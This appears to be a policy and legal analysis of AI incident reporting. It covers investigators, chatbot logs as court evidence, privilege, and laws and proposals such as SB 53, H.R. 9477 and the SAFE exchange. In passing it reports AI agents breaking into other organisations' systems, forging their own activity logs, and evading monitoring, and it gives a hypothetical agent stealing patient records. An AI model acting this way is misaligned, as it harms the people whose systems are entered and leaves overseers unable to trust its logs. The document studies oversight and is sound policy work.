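On one reading, the investigations could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic told the public more than the law clearly required and then faced demands for documents and testimony, as well as possible fines. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but no break-out so far has clearly met its narrow definition. Hoefer comes closest to arguing that the investigations discourage disclosure when he warns that candid reports could help plaintiffs and prosecutors. He treats this as a problem for the new reporting system to solve, and doesn't say that a company has already withheld anything.

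The other reading is that OpenAI and Anthropic are facing ordinary questions because their models entered other people's computers. A chemical company that poisoned a neighbour's well would expect an investigation even if it had reported the poisoning to the neighbour. In its statement, the White House takes this view and treats prompt notice as part of a company's duty to its victims. Ferguson also distrusts the companies' motives, and Walker reports his claim that AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. If he believes that, he has little reason to reward the companies for publicising their own failures.

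The dates support the second reading for the FTC, whose investigation began before the disclosures. They support it less for the AI Office, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more after judging their voluntary documents too thin, though it could hardly have ignored an attack that Hugging Face had already announced. None of these reports quotes an employee or a company's lawyer saying that fear of investigators led a company to withhold an incident. Such a person would have good reasons to stay silent, so the lack of quotes is only weak evidence that no company has done this.

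Investigations could also discourage reporting at some companies and encourage it at others. In the earlier model of self-reporting, the penalty *P* is 100, concealment adds 50, there is no leniency, and the incident has a 0.5 chance of surfacing even if the company stays silent. The expected penalty is therefore 100 for reporting and 75 for silence. If tougher enforcement raises *P* to 150, a company that has received no demand for documents faces an expected penalty of 150 for reporting and 100 for silence, so the advantage of silence doubles from 25 to 50. For a company that must hand over its incident files, the chance of discovery might rise to 0.8. The expected penalty for silence would then be 160, higher than the 150 for reporting.

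These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to look for a chilling effect among developers that the FTC hasn't yet approached. OpenAI and Anthropic may keep disclosing because investigators will probably see their files anyway, while a smaller company may see the trouble that disclosure caused them and decide against it. A study of only those two companies would then miss the effect.

How the investigations end will also affect whether other developers report incidents. Neither the FTC nor the Commission had fined either company over the incidents by early December. If they reduce penalties for prompt disclosure, as the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to do in 1995, other developers will have a reason to come forward. They will lose that reason if Anthropic has to pay as much for incidents it found and published itself as another company pays for hiding them.

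### What employees tell outside investigators

The investigations could affect what employees say long before affecting what companies publish. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays a CBS News report. Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR. An engineer who admits to METR that she ignored a warning might reasonably worry that the FTC will read METR's notes.

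Canadian accident investigators raised a similar worry about pilots but had no evidence to support it. METR could begin collecting such evidence now by recording how many employees decline an interview or ask for a lawyer, and comparing the numbers before and after any demand from the FTC.

The FTC could measure the effect on companies more directly. The documents it demanded should include records of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, including ones the companies never announced. FTC staff could calculate what share of these incidents the companies disclosed before and after 30 September, which would give a reporting ratio like the ones from hospitals, and could also check the dates on which the companies say they discovered each incident.

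## AI conversations as evidence in lawsuits and at work

The FTC asked AI companies for records of incidents. People suing OpenAI have asked more broadly for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which the company stored to run its product and in which usually nothing went wrong. Courts have treated these logs much like other business records. A newspaper's lawyers can therefore read a conversation about someone's homework or health, and victims' families can use a conversation that preceded a shooting as their main evidence.

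### The order to stop deleting conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had unlawfully used its articles to build their products. Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, and a dozen of the cases were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles in training and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. ChatGPT's logs are the obvious place to check what its answers reproduced, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

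On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, that nobody had shown the deleted ones were any different, and that the order disregarded its users' privacy.

Three days later, Wang (2025) refused in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She repeated an example she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to get around the Times paywall, then hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If people with something to hide delete more than others do, the surviving logs will understate the copying, even if there are billions of them. A company that searches its logs for dangerous misuse faces the same bias,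 because someone who used a chatbot to plan a crime has reason to delete the conversation.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations lasted about four and a half months, ending as of 26 September under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep saving the output of certain agreed accounts.

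### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing details that could identify users.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit, and that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million would be relevant. But the publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT copied their articles, and calculating that rate requires counting the answers that didn't copy them as well as those that did.

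Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI complied, and its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. OpenAI also complains on that page that Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case.

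Removing the identifying details proved difficult. In the first version, delivered in December 2025, OpenAI had used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. NASA's analysts can delete a few names from a pilot's report and leave a readable account, but people scatter personal details throughout their chatbot conversations, so thorough redaction can remove the evidence as well.

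In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The two sides still disagree about what is missing. In a July motion for sanctions, the publishers alleged that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By their account, OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20 million sample because it had deleted the ones originally selected. They also alleged that OpenAI had tools for searching its logs while telling the court it did not. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a large lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs'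 Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

OpenAI cited the sample in an October filing, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, about one in 830,000. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all because of the replaced conversations. To take an invented rate, if one in 10,000 of a million missing conversations had contained a copied article, they would add 100 cases, about four times as many as the expert found in the entire sample.

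By November both sides had asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a securities firm has reason to stop taping its brokers because the tapes would help its opponents. OpenAI's October filing shows that a company can also need its logs to defend itself. A company can't know in advance whether its logs will help or hurt it, so the possibility of a lawsuit gives it less reason to limit its records than the example suggests.

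### When the conversations are the main evidence

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not alerted the police. She opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California.

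OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had given no specific, compelling reason for secrecy, and that a blanket request was especially inappropriate when the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also failed to show that the US law against disclosing stored communications applies to ChatGPT.

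Corley ordered the conversations to be released on 8 December, except those about explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley declined because the case depends partly on how ChatGPT answered a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

Sealing would have hidden the conversations from the public, but the families' lawyers could still have used them. A privilege would have hurt the families' case far more. Conversations from before the ban can help establish what information OpenAI's staff had when they decided not to call the police, and the later ones record what ChatGPT told her after she came back. The families can't question her, so without the logs they would depend largely on OpenAI's account.

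Disclosure also benefits the public. CP24 cites a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards. Other developers who know about this failure can test their chatbots for it.

Plaintiffs sometimes have their own copy of the conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The parents could have described the conversations without OpenAI's help, but the flags existed only in its records. People hurt by a stranger who used a chatbot, as in Tumbler Ridge, start without the conversations or the flags.

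Both cases also show why a company might prefer not to review users' accounts. OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's account closely enough to ban her, and it now has to defend what it did next. A company that had never reviewed the account would not have that decision to defend, although the families could still argue that it should have reviewed it. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to review as negligence too, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine firms more heavily for violations the firms hadn't investigated.

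### Whether a person's own conversations are privileged

People who fear an investigation may ask a chatbot about it before they ask a lawyer. After prosecutors made clear that he was their target, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. The reports drew partly on what his lawyers had told him, and he later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

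In the first American ruling on the matter, Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that prosecutors could read them. He gave several reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, and the privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer.
- Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
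- Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so he was not acting for them when he prepared the documents.

On confidentiality, Rakoff drew on Stein's January ruling in the Times case. Stein had written that ChatGPT users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and which the company keeps in the normal course of business. That ruling concerned 20 million conversations by people who weren't parties to the copyright suit, and it helped prosecutors obtain a defendant's notes in a fraud case.

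Other courts have been more protective. A federal court in Michigan reached a contrasting result for a person who had used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a lawsuit (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Gil (2026), writing in Hebrew for the business newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's decision flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would also lose the privilege.

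Rakoff's reasoning matters for incident reports because engineers may well use chatbots to draft them. Suppose an engineer types that she ignored a warning, asks whether she has to mention it, and then leaves it out of the report. The log of her drafting still contains the admission. If she used a personal account and no lawyer had told her to use the chatbot, Rakoff's reasoning would give her little protection.

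He did suggest the answer might change if a lawyer had directed the work. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) accordingly advises businesses to have lawyers oversee any AI use in legal matters. That could protect the company, but it would protect the engineer less, because the privilege for a company's legal advice generally belongs to the company, which can waive it and give her words to a regulator.

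### What companies have changed

The clearest documented effect of the Times case on retention is that OpenAI kept user-deleted conversations until the order ended. It then resumed deleting them. A company that already faces a lawsuit can't lawfully destroy relevant logs, and the same applies to hospitals' operating-theatre recordings. A company that wants to keep less therefore has to cut its records before anyone sues.

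OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told business customers with no-storage contracts that the preservation order did not affect them, since there was no data to preserve. Not storing data protects these customers' privacy, but if an agent later misbehaves, OpenAI has no log of what it did. The contracts existed before the order, so they don't show that companies were reacting to lawsuits.

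Several people predicted or recommended a stronger reaction. In June 2025, Willison thought paying customers might move to providers whose deletion promises no court had overridden. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data. Neither named a company that had started deleting data sooner or lost customers because of the case. OpenAI did bring in outside lawyers after the Hugging Face attack, but companies hit by cyberattacks were doing that long before anyone sued over chatbot logs.

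Even ordinary storage practices can make an incident hard to find. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. An OpenAI engineer told the court that retrieving and processing a large sample of the compressed conversations would be slow and costly, though the plaintiffs dispute much of what he said. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. After that long, a company that stored its logs as OpenAI does would have had to restore compressed records before searching them.

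### Employees who hide their use of AI

Employers can log what their staff do with AI tools, which many staff would prefer to keep hidden. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57 per cent said they hid it and presented its output as their own, and 56 per cent said it had led them to make mistakes. These figures don't show whether the people who hid their use also hid their mistakes. They may have hidden their use only because they worried about looking lazy or replaceable.

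Research on other kinds of electronic monitoring gives some idea of how logging might affect them. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. They found these correlations:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
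| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slowness | 0.09 |

The effects are small. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in counterproductive behaviour. Part of the correlation may also arise because employers with a theft problem have more reason to install cameras.

In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues concluded that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment by the employer weakens the effect.

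Monitoring can still reduce the misconduct it detects. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to spot theft by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft that the software could identify fell by roughly a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent.

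The restaurant result resembles the routinely read log in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where people expect the employer to find out. The cheating experiment raises a different concern, that people who feel less responsible for their work may also feel less obliged to report problems with it. But stealing, cheating and working slowly are poor proxies for incident reporting. Software that stops a waiter from stealing doesn't give him any more reason to tell the manager about a leaking gas valve in the kitchen.

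None of these studies measured whether people report AI errors more or less often when their employer logs their use of AI. An employer could test this by varying who may read the logs. In some departments, managers could search the logs by name. In others, only a safety team could read them, and a gatekeeper would hold the names. The employer would compare the two groups' reporting ratios, using a sample of logs from each.

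That comparison would miss anyone who had switched to a personal chatbot account to avoid the log, because the employer would have no record of what they asked or of the errors that followed. A court might still obtain those conversations, since prosecutors obtained Heppner's conversations with Claude without his employer logging anything.

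## Laws and proposals to protect AI incident reports

None of the AI reporting laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois waives the penalty for an honest mistake by a company or an engineer, as NASA's scheme does for pilots. These laws mostly control who may read a report. One bill in the US Congress would go further and keep reports out of court, but the underlying interaction logs would still be open to discovery.

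### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act deals with logs and incident reports separately. Its logging rules don't apply yet and will cover only high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Its duty to report serious incidents already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who for now have no matching rule about what to log.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Office, which receives these reports, can also fine the developer. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential material, but the Act doesn't stop them from using a report as evidence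 against the company that sent it.

Zaheed Kara points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with one another.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The National Law Review puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally, usually every three months, according to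 the page for the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The reason lies in the definition, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take apart. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the remaining kind could apply, and it has three conditions:

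- the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring
- it did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour
- its behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two conditions, but that the third would be the hardest to meet. In July they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later that summer METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to show, but METR published this only after Snow had spoken. The definition also requires developers to know too much before they report. They often can't tell whether an event involved deception or a higher risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

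California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, and reports that employees make under the bill's whistleblower rules, from the state's public-records law. But it does not stop the attorney general from using a report, or the log behind it, against the developer. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

A company that broke this law by staying silent might never get caught. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft of the law would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that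 requirement. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that the state can learn to verify what companies tell it, but they agree that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside them too. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but only if the incident meets that definition.

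### What federal agencies recommend

Over the summer, the White House drew up its own framework for the most powerful models. According to Mills, the final version contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and officials did not let anyone photograph it when they presented it to companies at a meeting in early August.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published more detailed advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA defends civilian networks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and include retaining and analysing evidence, securing the systems that monitor agents, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

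The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have qualified as a control incident or a near miss. The definition excludes cases where an outsider manipulates the agent. If a hidden message in an email tricks an office assistant into leaking data, the agencies treat the assistant as having followed instructions, even though the company has just as much to learn from the failure.

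The forged logs at OpenAI show why the agencies want companies to secure their monitoring. If an agent can edit its own log, engineers and judges can't rely on it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch a model during tests. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that most developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for this because people can't read so much data.

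Guidance can't create a privilege or bind the Federal Trade Commission. A company that follows all ten practices will have no more protection than before, even though its evidence will be better and the government will have more of it.

### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky to report to the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a listed event had occurred. The list includes a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or get into systems without authorisation. It also covers stolen models and dangerous new abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons.

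Because an attempt is enough under the bill, many near misses would be reportable. A separate clause covers cases where something serious was likely to happen and only chance or an outsider prevented it. The bill excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, if the model was not in public use and would not behave that way in public use. OpenAI might have cited that exclusion in July, because it had asked its agents to hack something, although it had not asked them to hack Hugging Face.

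The seven days run from the date of discovery. Anthropic learned in August of a break-in that had happened in January, so that seven-month gap would not have violated the bill. The bill would require the developer to report the date of discovery, and it would let the department verify that date by inspecting records and demanding testimony. The department could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation, so a company that knew of an incident and hid it for 180 days could face up to $360 million in fines.

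H.R. 9477 is also the only one of these laws and proposals that would limit how others use a report. Nobody could use the report, or material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. No government could use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The report would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Agencies could still use the information to address a risk to national security or public safety, the department could still use it to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could still prove liability with information obtained independently of the report. PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists two Democratic co-sponsors who joined in August and shows no votes on the bill.

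Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives a month later, the same week OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new official at the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. A report would have to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model.

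Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public and developers' employees could also report incidents confidentially. Only officials who needed a report could see it, but state attorneys general, who also enforce consumer-protection laws, could sign up to receive the same reports. Florida's attorney general took OpenAI to court in September. A developer's confidential report could therefore go to an attorney general who was already suing the developer, and the bill does not restrict what the attorney general may do with the report. The bill's exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers outside assessors' reports but not incident reports, so the department would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold incident reports.

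Neither bill has become law, and neither specifies which interaction logs a developer must keep. The FRONTIER Act would, however, require companies to keep auditors' reports for years and to let auditors see their records.

### An exchange run by the industry

Companies have also proposed their own system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Red Hat and other organisations wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced on 4 August. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice.

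The draft sets out its deadlines and a list of evidence to keep, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes. A member would:

1. tell affected organisations as soon as possible
2. send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
3. publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate
4. report on repairs within 90 days
5. preserve the prompts, the agent's traces, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used

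Under the draft, a model's belief that it was in a simulation "may explain an incident", but members would still have to report unauthorised access to someone else's system. That rule would have settled how to classify Anthropic's July cases, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation.

The SAFE draft has no safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is weak evidence about the companies with the most to report, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance behind the draft, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company's lawyers could often delay it.

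Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, told Axios that the SAFE plan followed NASA's reporting scheme, with the software around an agent acting as its flight recorder. Aviation keeps incident reports separate from flight recordings and protects each differently. SAFE would combine candid reports with detailed logs, without the legal protection that aviation gives to either.

In GovAI's brief, Kara tries to deal with both by recommending that regulators specify what data developers must preserve and try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. He also wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The definition of an AI incident that Wei and Heim adopted in 2025 also included near misses, but they found no agreement in the field on how to define the term.

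### The rules side by side

| Rule | What to log | What to report, and when | Who receives it | Near misses | Use against the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028; logs kept at least six months | Serious incidents; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No separate duty | Report and log both usable |
| California SB 53 | No rule on interaction logs | Critical safety incidents; 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement if life is at risk | Only dangerous deception | Both usable, but the public can't request the report |
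| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No rule on interaction logs | Same definition; 72 hours | State authorities | Same as California | Both usable |
| Federal guidance, voluntary | Evidence of incidents | Control incidents, depending on severity | Affected parties, government, the public | Yes | Both usable |
| H.R. 9477, a bill | No rule on interaction logs | Listed behaviour and abilities; 7 days | Commerce Department | Failed attempts and lucky escapes | Report barred in cases against the developer; log usable |
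| FRONTIER Act, a bill | No rule on interaction logs | Critical safety incidents; 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Commerce Department, willing state attorneys general; law enforcement if life is at risk | Loss of control without harm | Both usable |
| SAFE, a draft | Prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions, credentials | Unauthorised access and data breaches, among others; 4 business days | SAFE | Some | Both usable |

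### Protecting the report but not the log

A law can protect just the words of a report, which is roughly what H.R. 9477 would do. It can also protect whatever an agency finds because of the report, as the FAA's rule on NASA reports does. Or it can protect the recording itself, as Canadian law protects cockpit audio unless a judge orders its release. No AI law or proposal in the table would protect the log in that way.

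There is a good case for letting plaintiffs read the log even when the report is protected. The log would exist whether or not anyone wrote a report, so a plaintiff who can read only the log is no worse off than if the company had not reported. Protecting logs would take away evidence that injured people have now. It would also let a company hide ordinary business records by attaching them to a report, much as passengers' lawyers feared that airlines would put every warning into ASAP.

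Protection for the report is worth less as the log becomes more complete. In the earlier model, suppose the log can prove the case by itself, so the penalty *P* is 150 whether or not the company reports. If the company stays silent, the event has a 0.2 chance of surfacing, and concealment adds 50 to the penalty, so the expected penalty is 40. If the company reports, the expected penalty is 150 multiplied by the chance that someone outside then demands the log. That is 30 if the chance stays at 0.2, but 135 if it rises to 0.9. Above about 0.27, silence has the lower expected penalty.

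Keeping a report's existence secret can matter more to a company than a rule against quoting the report in court. Under H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if danger was imminent and within 30 days otherwise. Any of them could tell a reporter about it, and a victim's lawyer could then ask for the log.

Neither bill requires a developer to tell the people whose systems its model entered, though SAFE and the federal guidance both recommend it, so victims might never hear of the incident. The right to obtain a log is of little use to people who, like two of the victims in Anthropic's July cases, don't know they have a reason to ask for one. But once a company must tell its victims, the chance that somebody demands the log is close to 1. For reporting to become the better choice in the example, concealment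 would then have to add 600 instead of 50, or the chance of discovery would have to reach 0.75.

The daily fines in H.R. 9477 could easily add up to a penalty that large for a company caught not reporting. They would do less to improve the quality of reports, because a frightened developer can meet a deadline with a few vague sentences. The protection may do more to get developers to explain why an incident happened than to get them to file a report.

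The bill also does not define "obtained independently", so judges would have to settle disputes over what it means. Suppose the Commerce Department shares a report with the FTC, and an FTC lawyer learns from it that an AI agent broke into a bank on 3 March. She then demands the developer's logs for that day. The developer will say that she knew where to look only because of the report, and the FTC will say that it would have asked for the whole month's logs anyway. An agency could avoid the dispute by keeping its investigators away from the reports, but that would remove much of the benefit of sharing them.

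### One incident under H.R. 9477 and under SAFE

Suppose a developer uses an agent to collect clinics' opening hours from the web. One evening, a monitor flags the agent for trying passwords on another site, and an engineer marks the alert as a false alarm. The next day, the agent finds a password that a clinic's contractor left in public code, logs in to the clinic's booking system and copies 4,000 patients' appointments. The developer discovers all this on Monday 1 March 2027. Patients later sue the developer for negligence.

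Under SAFE, the developer tells the clinic at once and sends a confidential report by Friday 5 March. If H.R. 9477 were law and covered the model, the developer would also have to report to the Commerce Department by Monday 8 March. The table shows what the patients' lawyers could get through discovery in each system. It leaves out anything ordinary legal privilege covers, such as advice from the company's lawyers.

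| Document | Under H.R. 9477 | Under SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction log of the break-in | Yes | Yes |
| The monitor's alert and the engineer's dismissal of it | Yes | Yes |
| Staff messages from that week | Yes, unless written only to prepare the report | Yes |
| Engineers' analysis, written to repair the fault | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the clinic | Yes, if the developer sent one | Yes |
| Report to the Commerce Department, and drafts made only for it | No | Not applicable |
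| Confidential report to SAFE | Not applicable | Yes, probably under a confidentiality order |

The patients can prove the break-in and the missed warning under either system. Under H.R. 9477, they can't read the developer's explanation to the government, which might be that two reviewers were handling 900 alerts a day. They could still question a manager under oath about staffing, but they would have to think of it themselves.

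The bill wouldn't protect the engineers' analysis, which is the document other people could learn most from. Engineers write it to repair the system as well as to inform the report, so the report isn't its "sole purpose". A cautious developer would keep frank discussion in papers written only for the Commerce Department and send its engineers a bare list of changes. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers did something very similar after cyberattacks, and companies learned less as a result. Congress could avoid this by also protecting analysis done for safety, which is closer to the 2005 patient-safety Act's approach, but judges would then have to decide which engineering documents qualified.

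SAFE's members would promise each other confidentiality, but a court could override that promise. The Linux Foundation says the exchange respects existing legal obligations, which include court orders. A judge would probably treat the report much as the judge in Lexington treated Comair's ASAP reports, letting the patients' lawyers read it but not publish it.

A developer that reported an incident to both SAFE and the Commerce Department would lose much of the bill's protection. The SAFE report is due first, contains many of the same facts, and is written for a purpose other than informing the Commerce Department. The patients could therefore get from it most of what they couldn't get from the protected report. If Congress passed H.R. 9477 as written, developers would have a new reason to stay out of SAFE or to report very little to it.

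Another gap is that the bill bars the report only from cases "against the covered model developer" that submitted it. If the patients sued the clinic over the leaked password, the clinic could ask the developer for the report to show that the agent was to blame.

### The engineer who dismissed the alert

Under the same wording, H.R. 9477 would protect the engineer's employer from its own report, but it would not stop the employer from using that report to dismiss her. It also would not keep the report out of a lawsuit or prosecution that named only her. Her managers would write the report, and they might find it easier to explain one person's mistake than to admit they had assigned two people to read 900 alerts.

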